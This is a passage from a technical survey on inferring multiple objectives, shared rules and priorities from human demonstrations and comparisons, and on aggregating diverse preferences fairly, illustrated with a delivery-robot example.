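4. The two preference answers then share 1 − p at each end. Neither can reach p, so both keep some probability. By the argument in step 1, both are constant along the whole line.
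5. Three answers now have constant probabilities, so "equal" does too. It is zero at the ends, so it is zero in the middle, where it was supposed to be the most likely answer.

In Drago and colleagues' model, only "incomparable" answers weaken the guarantee that error shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. The guarantee holds if a program finds the best fit. If it settles in a local minimum instead, the bound on its error includes a term proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", and more data doesn't reduce this term. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people whose objectives conflict most often. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues describe how to find the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems. Finding an efficient method for three is an open problem.

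### How much of the reward vector the answers reveal

As the section on altruism explained, combined rewards alone can't show whether the objectives are speed and safety or "haste" (90% speed, 10% safety) and "caution" (the reverse). "Incomparable" answers help because they show where the objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues assume that each objective is a weighted sum of known features, that the researcher knows how many objectives there are, and that the comparisons are varied enough. Under these assumptions, a researcher with unlimited answers can identify the sum of the objectives. If there are only two objectives and the researcher also knows κ, each one can be identified too, though not which is which.

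If κ is unknown, the researcher has to pick a value. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the researcher assumes 0.625. The objectives that fit the answers are then exactly haste and caution. A user can move the weight on haste from 0 to 1, but the resulting speed weight only goes from 0.1 to 0.9. If the true κ is 0.25 and the guess is still 0.625, the speed weight only goes from 0.3 to 0.7, and the robot never follows C. Drago and colleagues still recommend guessing high, because every policy remains Pareto-optimal, whereas a guess that is too low can put a negative weight on an objective.

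With three objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well, even if κ is known. This is because the model depends only on the sum and the spread of the differences, and rotating the three objectives around the line where all are equal changes neither. If the learned objectives are rotated half a turn from the true ones, a user who puts all their weight on the first learned objective gets a policy with a weight of −1/3 on the true first objective and 2/3 on each of the others. Drago and colleagues prove that policies for nearly equal weights are still Pareto-optimal. For more extreme weights, another policy may be better on every objective by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective. With more than three objectives, they say the guarantees become vacuous.

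The program may also recover objectives that the designer didn't have in mind. For example, the person with a speed weight between 0.5 and 0.7 states a preference only when the same option is better at both ends of that range. If their answers follow the model, the two "objectives" behind them are the combined rewards at 0.5 and at 0.7. The learned policies will suit this person well, but they won't include C, and other people who want more safety can't use them to get it.

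The only experiment used a grid of 25 squares and a simulated person who followed the model exactly. From 5,000 comparisons, with κ known, the program recovered two objectives. It recovered the one for reaching a target square almost perfectly, and got the overall pattern right for the one for staying near the top row. When the researchers added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, the program wrongly included part of the obstacle penalty in the other two, as the theory predicts. They didn't test the method with people, who might also answer "incomparable" because they are tired or the question is unclear. Drago and colleagues recognise this second kind of incomparability but don't model it.

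### A cone of weights from forced choices

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) also tries to learn a range of weights, called a *cone*, but people have to choose one option in every comparison. It defines a person as preferring one policy to another if *some* weighting in the cone gives it a higher score, so a person can prefer each of two policies to the other. For example, with speed weights from 0.5 to 0.7, A scores higher than B at 0.7 and lower at 0.5. If the cone contains every possible weighting, this happens with any two policies that each do better than the other on some objective.

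Requiring *every* weighting to agree would remove the contradiction and match the representation that Dubra and colleagues describe. But the person would then have no preference between A and B, and the theory would need an account of what they do when forced to choose.

Cherukuri and Lala's proofs avoid the problem by assuming that a single set of weights produces all the answers, through the Bradley–Terry model. They also assume that returns differ by a limited amount, that the cone isn't too wide, and that the compared options differ in enough ways to reveal the weight on every objective. To recover the Pareto front to within an error of ε, with a probability of failure of at most p, they state that the number of comparisons N needs to be at most

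$$N=O\!\left(\frac{d\,\log(1/p)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

and that no method can manage with fewer than about d/ε² in the worst case. Halving the error would therefore take four times as many comparisons. The proof of the first bound contains a slip, since its steps as written give ε⁴ instead of ε². The stated rate is still plausible, because ε² is standard for estimating one set of weights from such data.

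If one set of weights produces all the answers, there is no range to learn. Cherukuri and Lala build the cone by fitting the weights many times to different samples of the data, so its width reflects uncertainty in the estimated weights. With enough comparisons the cone would shrink to a single line, but asking more questions wouldn't remove a person's inability to rank A and B. Their algorithm also needs the reward vectors in advance, although they present it as a way to recover those vectors.

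The main test was a simulated thermostat that trades energy against comfort. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7, and the method inferred 0.23 and 0.77 on average. Fitting a single set of weights was almost as accurate, with a total error of 0.139 compared with the method's 0.136. The cone produced more varied policies, but the simulated person had exact weights, so this variety came from estimation error rather than from anything the person was undecided about.

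### Can demonstrations reveal incomparability?

A demonstrator can't answer "incomparable", because they always do something. If the person with the range from 0.5 to 0.7 has to deliver a parcel, they will follow A or B, and either choice looks like the behaviour of someone with exact weights. If they follow A on some days and B on others, a standard IRL method will estimate weights that make them close to indifferent.

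Repeated demonstrations can provide a version of the small-improvement test. Suppose we improve A slightly, perhaps by clearing a corridor. An indifferent person should now switch to A, while someone who finds A and B incomparable may go on using both. Random mistakes complicate the test. A noisy but indifferent person might only go from choosing A 50% of the time to 55%, and detecting a change that small takes roughly 400 choices. But we can measure this noise by also offering a choice between the improved A and the original. Someone who reliably chooses the improved A notices the improvement and cares about it. If they still split their choices between the improved A and B, indifference is a poor explanation.

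The person may instead have exact weights that change from day to day, which would explain their choices just as well. Suppose their speed weight each day is a random number between 0.5 and 0.7. They will choose A over B on 37.5% of days, the improved A over B on 50%, and the improved A over the original every time. Someone who can't rank A and B, and picks between them arbitrarily, could produce the same record. Recordings could therefore show that a person has no single fixed set of weights, but not whether they are undecided or keep changing their mind.

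Designers could give demonstrators a way to avoid choosing, such as a button that pauses the robot and asks for help. The experiments on deferral suggest that people would press it more often when the options conflict. However, an IRL method would probably infer that the demonstrator likes pausing, unless its designers specified what the button meant. Pausing also delays the parcel, so the people who care most about speed would press the button least, even when they were undecided.

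## Rules, priorities and thresholds that weights cannot express

People can know exactly what they want even when no set of weights describes it. Someone who never parks in a disabled bay, however late they are, is following a rule rather than trading convenience against courtesy. Likewise, the residents of the delivery robot's building may disagree about speed and safety but all agree that the robot must stay out of the playground.

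### Learning shared rules and individual weights together

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn both kinds of preference from the same recordings. Their method, MOCI, assumes that all demonstrators obey the same rules but weigh the objectives differently, as aggressive and cautious drivers do under one speed limit. The rules are a set C of forbidden states. Each recording comes from one of K types of demonstrator, and type k has its own weights $\mathbf w_k$. A run ξ that enters a forbidden state has probability zero. Any other run has the probability

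$$P(\xi\mid C,\mathbf w_k)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathbf w_k\cdot\mathbf V(\xi)\big)}{Z(C,\mathbf w_k)}$$

where **V**(ξ) lists the run's total on each objective and Z adds up the exponentials for all the runs that the rules allow.

The recordings have no labels, so MOCI has to sort them as it learns:

1. Estimate the probability that each type of demonstrator made each recording.
2. Adjust each type's weights to fit the recordings, counting a recording in proportion to the probability that this type made it.
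3. Try forbidding each state that no recording visits, and forbid the one that makes the recordings most probable. Repeat until the best remaining candidate improves the fit by less than a chosen threshold.
4. Return to step 1, and stop when the fit no longer improves.

Researchers have to choose K in advance.

### A rule, or something nobody wanted

Step 3 needs a threshold because forbidding an unvisited state never makes the fit worse. Doing so removes some runs from Z, so the probability of each recording rises or stays the same. Without a threshold, MOCI would forbid nearly every unvisited state.

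The size of the improvement in fit distinguishes a rule from a lack of interest. If the current weights predict that a share q of a type's runs would pass through a state, forbidding that state raises the log-probability of each of that type's recordings by −ln(1 − q). Suppose the playground is on the quickest route and the model predicts that 60% of runs will cross it. If none do, forbidding it raises the log-probability of each recording by 0.92. Forbidding a dead end behind the bins, which the model predicts in 1% of runs, raises it by only 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, one of the values that Shah and colleagues tried, MOCI forbids the playground but not the dead end.

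Scobee and Sastry (2019) introduced this test in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and applied it to demonstrators with a single known reward. In their simulation, one rule forbade a diagonal move that led away from the goal. Their method didn't detect the rule because demonstrators would hardly ever have made that move even without it.

Demonstrators with different priorities can make a rule easier to find. If careful people would cross the playground in only 2% of runs without a rule, their avoiding it is weak evidence that a rule exists, while the fast people's detour is strong evidence. With equal numbers of both, the average improvement in fit is 0.47, far above the threshold. Forbidding an unvisited state can't make any type's fit worse, so whether the rule is accepted depends on the total improvement, although Shah and colleagues describe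 a rule as something that must improve the fit for every type at once. One type can therefore supply almost all the evidence for a rule that then applies to everyone.

MOCI can still confuse a rule with a dislike, because it learns the rules and the weights from the same recordings. Suppose two routes are equally good, except that one crosses a patch of water. The model predicts that half of the runs will cross it, so if nobody does, forbidding the water improves the fit by 0.69. But step 2 may already have learned that people dislike water. If the dislike is 3 points, the model predicts that only 4.7% of runs will cross, the improvement falls to 0.049, and MOCI infers no rule. The difference matters once the dry route gets longer. A person who dislikes water by 3 points will cross it to avoid a detour they dislike by 4 points, while a person who follows a rule won't. *Learning Soft Constraints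 From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) mentions this kind of ambiguity as the difficulty in learning rewards and constraints together, and assumes the reward is known.

Observing people before the rule exists would help. Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from recordings of people walking across an empty floor, then looked for new rules in recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The method located the obstacle but also marked three clear squares.

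The more recent *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that learns how the environment responds to actions, then generates variations on each demonstration that would have earned more reward. If a good demonstrator passed up such a similar but better alternative, a rule probably forbade it. The method doesn't need demonstrations that break the rule, but its main version again requires a known reward.

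### How well MOCI works

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small simulated grids with four kinds of terrain: grass, rocks, water and plain ground. Two programs moved between opposite corners by short routes. One preferred grass and the other rocks, and neither could enter water. On a grid of 36 squares, MOCI received a shuffled mix of ten recordings from each program. It recovered both preferences and identified the water squares as forbidden, but it also forbade several harmless squares that neither program had visited.

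We should expect such mistakes with 20 recordings. A square that demonstrators would cross in 5% of runs is just important enough to pass a threshold of 0.05, but there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 recordings includes a crossing. With 100 recordings, the chance is under 1%. A higher threshold also reduces false rules but risks missing real ones.

On a grid of 25 squares, Shah and colleagues compared MOCI with two methods that assume a single type of demonstrator with a known reward. One, MLCI, is a later version of Scobee and Sastry's method. The other, from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses a neural network to represent the rules. MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, equivalent to getting less than one square wrong. MLCI's was 0.25, or about six squares, and the neural network's was 0.36, or about nine. MOCI took over twice as long as MLCI, but the neural network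 took 13 times as long as MOCI.

Another test suggests that most of this advantage comes from something other than MOCI's handling of different preferences, perhaps from learning the reward instead of taking a fixed one as given. MOCI was run 50 times allowing for two types of demonstrator and 50 times allowing for only one, on the same mixed recordings. The error in the rules was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. Separating the types still matters for learning what each person wants, but these tests give little evidence that it helps to find the rules.

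Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already studied shared rules among people with different goals in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Their method allows only policies whose average returns some mixture of the demonstrators' policies could match. It treats everything else as unsafe, without trying to distinguish what the demonstrators avoided because of a rule from what simply didn't interest them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a "worst-case" constraint. It guarantees safety but disadvantages anyone whose wishes differ from the demonstrators'. If the robot's demonstrators follow only A and C, the method excludes B because an unknown rule might forbid B's combination of returns, even though B is safer than A.

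### When people follow different rules

MOCI can find only rules that no demonstrator breaks. If even one recording crosses the playground, including by mistake, MOCI drops the rule against crossing it from the list of candidates. Some rules also apply only to certain people. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies demonstrators who obey different rules, such as cars and trucks that must keep different distances from the vehicle ahead.

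The method estimates how often each type of demonstrator takes each action in each state, and assigns each recording to the type that makes it most probable. It considers whole recordings because two types may behave alike for much of a run. It then infers separate rules for each type, trains a policy for each type, and repeats the process. In simulations with four robot bodies, two types of robot had to stay out of opposite areas. The trained policies never broke their own type's rule with two of the bodies, but broke it in 25–55% of runs with the other two. Methods that fitted one rule to all demonstrators did worse, breaking at least one type's rule in about two-thirds of runs or more with every body.

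Qiao and colleagues assume that everyone has the same reward and different rules, while MOCI assumes the reverse. In a preliminary test with highway recordings, Qiao and colleagues' 2023 method learned that one group of drivers stayed at least 20 metres from the car ahead and another at least 40. MOCI would have had to represent the difference as a stronger preference for distance. Neither method can distinguish a driver who keeps 40 metres on principle from one who finds it more comfortable, though the distinction would probably matter to both drivers.

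### A policy that no weights select

Weights can also fail to express preferences that involve no prohibition. For example, no weights select the robot's policy D (4, 7.5), although neither B (7, 7) nor C (1, 9) beats it on both objectives (see the first section).

A coin toss between B and C averages (4, 8), but no single delivery has those returns, so the average alone doesn't make D unnecessary. A resident waiting for medicine might need a speed of at least 3 and a safety of at least 7.2 on every delivery. B isn't safe enough and C is too slow, so every delivery chosen by coin toss fails, even though the average meets both thresholds. If D performs the same way on each run, it always meets both.

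Let u be a person's utility, here 1 if a delivery meets both thresholds and 0 if it doesn't. For the coin toss,

$$u\big(\mathbb E[\mathbf V]\big)=1\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb E\big[u(\mathbf V)\big]=0$$

With a weighted sum the two quantities are always equal, so a method that uses weights can't represent the difference. Averages are reasonable for quantities such as an annual electricity bill, where good and bad days cancel out, but they don't help a resident whose medicine is late today. Methods for learning limits from behaviour often use averages too. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* recovers limits on average totals, but not limits that hold with a given probability, which it leaves to future work.

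A learner can infer such a utility from behaviour only if it considers the reward collected so far as well as the current state. If a slow start has used up most of the time allowed, the resident may want the robot to hurry through a corridor where they would otherwise prefer caution. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses this dependence on past reward to infer a person's attitude to risk. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which utility increases linearly with total reward.

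### What a single reward cannot express

Nearly all the methods so far use *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Skalse and Abate ask when a single reward of this kind can rank every policy the way a person would. They prove that if the person ranks policies by their average returns on several objectives, it is possible only when the ranking comes from a weighted sum. They give four examples that fail outside trivial cases, and the robot's policies can illustrate them:

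| How the person ranks policies | Order for the robot |
|---|---|
| Safety first, with speed only to break ties | C, D, B, A |
| By the worse of the two returns | B, D, A, C |
| By how many thresholds they meet (speed 3, safety 7.2) | D, then A, B and C tied |
| By speed, once safety is at least 7.2 | D, C, B, A |

A single reward gives a coin toss between two policies the average of their scores. If two policies score equally, every mixture of them therefore gets that same score. On a graph of speed against safety, policies with equal scores lie along a straight line, as they do for a weighted sum. Under a threshold rule, or a rule that scores a policy by the worse of its two returns, they lie along lines with corners, so a single reward cannot express these rules.

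The result also applies when the objectives are different people's rewards, so a robot that always tries to help whoever is worst off can't be following a single Markovian reward. Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

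Caution about risk causes a similar problem. Someone may prefer a reliable 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this preference with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can reproduce such a utility across all possible runs, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. If two rewards rank all runs identically, one's returns must equal the other's multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so they cannot be a curved function of the other's.

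They also consider instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". If we knew a building's full layout, we could list the places with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. But a locked door would change the list, so no single reward function expresses the instruction in every building.

These results concern rankings of all policies. Any single policy that doesn't choose at random, even D, is optimal under *some* Markovian reward, because we could reward the robot for each move that policy would make. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

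### Absolute priority

The first row of the table is a *lexicographic* order, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces such orders to dropping one axiom of standard utility theory, *continuity*. This axiom requires that if a prompt delivery is better than a late one, and a late one is better than hitting a child, then some gamble between a prompt delivery and hitting a child is exactly as good as a late delivery. Someone who gives safety absolute priority rejects this, because they consider any chance of hitting the child, however small, worse than a late delivery. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that dropping continuity and keeping the other axioms leads to a list of utilities, compared in order.

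Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called "Safety First", which makes any chance of disaster worse than every safe option. The agent then compares the probabilities of disaster, and considers reward only if they are equal. Taken literally, this rule is impractical. Every route through a building carries some risk, and two routes rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the agent would almost never consider speed.

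A more realistic version ignores small differences. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, infer both the order of priorities and the size of difference that people ignore. With two objectives, their model gives the probability of choosing x over y as

$$P(x\succ y)=P_1(x\succ y)+P_1(x\approx y)\,P_2(x\succ y)$$

Here $P_1(x\succ y)$ is the probability that x is noticeably better on the first objective, and $P_1(x\approx y)$ is the probability that there is no noticeable difference. The second objective decides only when there is no noticeable difference on the first.

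The lexicographic model was applied to liver transplants in the United States, using 2.45 million comparisons between the patient who was matched with an organ and others on the waiting list. The two objectives were *need*, measured by how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and *benefit*, the number of days of life the organ would add. The model put need first. Once one patient's need exceeded another's by more than about 65 days, no difference in benefit could outweigh it. A single reward fitted to the same data would let 104 extra days of benefit outweigh 65 days of need. The lexicographic result matches the transplant system, which offers organs to the sickest patients first and lets their doctors decline an organ that would do too little good. But these are the priorities of an institution with written rules, and individuals' priorities may be less orderly.

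Ignoring small differences can make preferences circular. Suppose a resident puts safety first but ignores differences of up to 1.6 points. They prefer B to D, because D is slower and only 0.5 points safer. They prefer D to C, because C is slower still and only 1.5 points safer than D. But C is 2 points safer than B, so they prefer C to B. Hüyük and colleagues give a similar example to show that no single reward could represent their model. Whichever of the three policies a robot chooses, the resident will prefer one of the others.

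### How far weights can go

Weights with large penalties can imitate many of these preferences. If every other reward is between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, those rewards can never add up to more than 10 points after discounting. A penalty above 10 for each step into the playground will then keep the robot out, provided that there is a way around and the robot controls where it goes. Small weights can also imitate absolute priority. Any speed weight above 0 and below 0.14 ranks the robot's four policies in exactly the safety-first order.

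Weights also take less data to learn. Abbeel and Ng showed that the number of demonstrations a learner needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features, whereas thresholds, tolerances and an order of priority all add unknowns. A simpler model can lose little accuracy. Hüyük and colleagues simulated doctors whose first priority was to keep cancer patients' white blood cells above a safe level and whose second was to shrink tumours. Their lexicographic model predicted 92.4% of new preferences, and a single learned reward predicted 89.1%.

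Penalties work less well when outcomes depend on chance. With a penalty of 100, a 1% risk of rolling into the playground lowers the robot's expected score by one point, so it will accept that risk to gain two. Raising the penalty reduces the risk the robot will accept, but never to zero. Many people would consider accepting some risk sensible, since a robot that accepted none would never leave the depot. But Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that in a weighted sum, a high score on one value can hide a severe violation of another. They recommend strict priorities or constraints where a value should not be traded for others.

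Limits on averages are a harder case. Suppose safety must average at least 7.5 and a person wants as much speed as possible. The best policy follows B on 75% of deliveries and C on the rest. A single reward makes this mixture optimal only if B and C score equally, but then B alone is optimal too, so a robot trained on that reward may follow B every time and break the limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that for some problems, every reward IRL could infer has an optimal policy that breaks the limits.

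They also prove that a single penalty may not work for two people who obey the same limit. Say that choosing B over C gains the first person 6 points of speed and the second person, who cares about battery life, 3 points. Both choose the same mixture of B and C because both want as much of B as the limit allows. To make B and C score equally, the penalty would have to subtract exactly 6 more points from B than from C for the first person, and 3 more for the second. Keeping the limit separate from the rewards avoids this conflict.

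Penalties and weights that work in one environment may also fail in the next. A resident who puts safety strictly first will always choose C, and a speed weight of 0.1 reproduces this choice. Suppose a new lift then gives the robot a policy with returns of (8, 8.9), which is much faster than C and slightly less safe. The resident still wants C, but at a weight of 0.1 the new policy scores 8.81 against C's 8.2. Only a speed weight below about 0.014 would have kept the robot on C, and we could not have learned that from the earlier recordings. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise warns that we can fold a limit into a modified reward that explains a person's behaviour, but that reward may no longer be right when the environment or the limit changes.

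## What the methods share, and whether they serve a diverse public

The seven main methods start from different evidence and recover different things. In this table, a "new weighting" is a set of priorities that nobody demonstrated or stated during training.

| Method | Input | Source of the objectives | What it recovers | New weightings? | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL (2022) | Labelled demonstrations, then comparisons | One learned reward per demonstrator, plus an optional hand-written one | One tuned policy | Only with more questions and training | No |
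| ParIRL (2024) | Recordings of two contrasting demonstrators | Learned, without names | A range of policies | Yes, between the two demonstrators | No |
| MA-BC (2026) | Demonstrations, usually labelled | None | One policy per demonstrator | No | No |
| Altruism inference (2026) | Recordings of agents in changing groups | Each agent's own learned reward | Own rewards and altruism levels | Yes, for levels of altruism | No |
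| SVSL-P (2026) | Comparisons on each value and overall | Researchers name the values, and answers define them | Shared rewards, cluster weights and an adjustable policy | Yes | No |
| Four-answer comparisons (2026) | Comparisons that allow "incomparable" | Learned from features that researchers list | A reward vector | Yes, after more training | No |
| MOCI (2026) | Unlabelled demonstrations | Researchers list them | Shared rules, and weights for each type of demonstrator | Yes, after more training | No |

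The last column is the same for every method because programs supplied the demonstrations and answers in all the main experiments. The Swiss rail data that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used in 2025 came from people, but consisted of single choices between trips. No one in these projects picked a policy, lived with it for a while and said whether it suited them.

All the methods except MA-BC also combine rewards in a weighted sum, though MOCI adds constraints. In every method, someone picks the demonstrators, lists the features or sets the number of types before learning starts, and these choices limit which differences between people the system can represent.

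### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways an AI system can be pluralistic. *Overton* pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of political ideas the public finds acceptable, means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. *Steerable* pluralism means faithfully adopting a particular perspective on request. *Distributional* pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. They wrote mainly about language models but expect the definitions to apply to actions too.

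A policy set mostly supplies steerability. Sorensen and colleagues define this for trade-offs. Let $M_f$ be the system when someone steers it towards priorities f, which score any behaviour with a single number. The system is steerable if

$$f(M_f)\;\ge\; f(M_{f'})\quad\text{for every other available } f'$$

In other words, nobody could get a better result by entering someone else's priorities. The delivery robot passes if it looks up the best of policies A, B and C for each weight. The ParIRL network in the earlier example fails, because a user who entered 0.67 got B and could have got A, which suited them better, by entering a higher number.

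A robot that ignores its settings and always follows B also passes, since every setting gives the same result. So it helps to also add up the scores $f(M_f)$, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest for a benchmark. For speed weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a robot that always follows B totals 14, while one that switches between A and C totals 15.8.

A policy set could support Overton pluralism by letting residents watch the robot follow A, B and C before choosing. But Pareto-optimal policies aren't necessarily reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. A set that covers all weights includes a policy for someone who doesn't care about safety at all, which perhaps nobody would defend. It also leaves out D, which the resident waiting for medicine had a good reason to want. MA-BC's smaller set may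 be a better starting point, because somebody actually behaves in each of those ways. The robot also has to follow one policy at a time, whereas a language model can describe several views in one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this.

Distributional pluralism requires knowing how common each set of priorities is, which SVSL-P's clusters could provide. But distributional pluralism would be a bad way to run a shared robot. Suppose two residents have a speed weight of 0.8 and a third has 0.2. Their favourite policies are A, A and C, so a robot that matches the population follows A on two-thirds of its deliveries and C on the rest. The two residents who favour speed would each score this mix at 6.5 and the third would score it at 4.9, but all three would score B at 7.

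Matching a population makes more sense in a simulation. Sorensen and colleagues mention modelling the drivers on a road, and engineers could test a robot among simulated drivers whose styles appear in realistic proportions. Even then, a model can match the overall proportions and still be wrong about each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, one that chooses an option 80% of the time and one that chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still gets the overall rate of 50% right.

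### Serving each person separately

If each resident has their own robot, the three can have policies A, A and C, which they score at 8.4, 8.4 and 7.4. Nobody has to compromise, and the remaining problem is to find the right policy for each person.

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose doing this without asking. Their system would start with a default policy, monitor the user's face or tone of voice, and work out which objective had disappointed them. It would then switch to another policy in the set, perhaps a neighbouring one to avoid an abrupt change. The policies stay fixed, so the system can keep a separate setting for each user. The paper describes a design but doesn't report a test. The hardest part is probably working out what a reaction is about, because a resident may frown at the robot's speed or at the bill inside the parcel. Harland and colleagues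 also accept that the system must make a mistake before it can correct itself, and suggest that it should explain its behaviour and make amends.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets each person choose from a set of policies. It learns a separate reward for each of several teachers from comparisons, much as MORAL does from demonstrations, then trains policies for many weightings of the *teachers*. In one example, two teachers judge a robot with three native objectives (speed, jump height and energy use), so the learned reward vector has only two parts. LEMUR, like MORAL, therefore can't serve priorities outside the teachers' range.

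Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a separate goal from pluralism, because satisfying one user doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. The two goals also differ in practice, because the fast residents' robots use the same corridor as the careful resident, who may mind being brushed past by a neighbour's robot as much as by their own. The residents therefore have to decide together how robots should move in the corridor, even though each of them owns one.

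### One policy for everybody

Now suppose the three residents share one robot. Their scores are:

| Policy | Each fast resident | Careful resident | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | 8.4 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| B (7, 7) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C (1, 9) | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Averaging their speed weights gives 0.6, and the robot follows B. Averaging their scores must give the same answer, because the scores are weighted sums. In a majority vote, A wins by two to one against either alternative. If we protect whoever is worst off, we choose B, because nobody scores it below 7.

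The average is close to the point where the robot's choice changes. If a fourth resident moves in with a speed weight of 0.8, the average weight rises to 0.65 and the robot switches to A. One of the original fast residents could also cause the switch by falsely claiming a speed weight of 1, which would raise the average to 0.67. A vote doesn't reward this kind of exaggeration, since a fast resident would vote for A anyway and can't make that vote count for more.

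Demonstrations alone may not even determine the average. If we watch two people follow A and one follow C, we learn only that the first two have speed weights above 0.625 and the third has one below 0.25. Their average could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.75, so either A or B could be best for it. The same demonstrations do determine the majority vote, because they show each person's favourite, and two of the three favour A.

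Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, explains why no rule is best in every respect. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no method of turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
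- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides.

Majority voting violates the first condition because majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, if we add quietness as an objective, the robot might have policies P, Q and R with returns of (10, 0, 5), (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10) for speed, safety and quietness. If each of three residents cares about a single, different objective, two of them prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P, so every policy loses a vote to one of the others.

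This can't happen with A, B and C. Nobody who weighs only speed and safety puts B last, so each person likes policies less the further they are from that person's favourite. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting then picks the favourite of the median person, who here has a speed weight of 0.8. The same holds for any set of policies chosen by weights on two objectives, but it isn't guaranteed with three.

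Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so we can avoid it by using scores, which also show how much each person gains or loses. But then we have to compare one person's points with another's, and we can't learn how from behaviour, as we saw in the section on altruism. The worst-off rule also depends on where each person's scale begins. If we add 5 points to all of the careful resident's scores, that resident behaves as before, but the lowest scores for A, B and C become 8.4, 7 and 2.6, so the rule now chooses A. IRL usually can't identify such a constant, so protecting the worst-off requires information from outside the recordings, such as an agreement about what counts as an unacceptable delivery.

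### Rules between the average and the worst-off

A group doesn't have to choose between averaging and protecting whoever is worst off. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of rules that runs from one to the other. For n people with scores $u_1,\dots,u_n$, it is

$$W_\alpha=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

where α sets how much the group dislikes inequality. At α = 0 this is the average, and as α grows without limit it approaches the lowest score. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean, also called *Nash welfare*, takes its place. With three fast residents and one careful one, the average favours A, with 7.2 against 7. Once α passes about 0.53, B wins.

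Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train policies with a different rule, *generalised Gini welfare*. It sorts the scores from worst to best and gives the worst the largest weight:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,u_{(i)},\qquad \omega_1>\omega_2>\dots>\omega_n>0$$

Here $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest score, and the weights $\omega_i$ sum to one. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, A's score for the four residents falls to 6.48, and B wins again.

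They prove that a set of policies built for linear weights always includes one that is best by this rule, as long as random mixtures of the policies count as part of the set. A set made to serve individuals can therefore also serve a group that wants to be fair. For example, when building work rules out B, the robot has to use A or C. The worst-off resident then gets 3.6 or 2.6, but tossing a coin before each delivery gives everyone an average of 5.5.

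Siddique and colleagues also argue that a fair agent should remember who has already benefited. In their example, one party has 10 points and the other has none, and the agent can either give 10 points to the second party or give 5 to each. The score weights the smaller amount by 0.8 and the larger by 0.2. If the agent counts only future points, the even split scores 5 and giving all 10 to the second party scores 2. If it also counts past points, the even split leaves the parties with 15 and 5 and scores 7, while giving all 10 to the second party leaves them with 10 each and scores 10.

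The objectives in the three tests were the populations of two endangered species, three kinds of resource on a grid, and sales of seven advertised products. The proposed methods got the highest welfare scores in all three. Nobody has shown that people would find the results fair, and it isn't obvious that objectives such as speed and safety deserve equal treatment in the way that people do. Unusually, the weights let a user set how strongly the agent should favour whichever objective is behind, but not which objective matters more to them.

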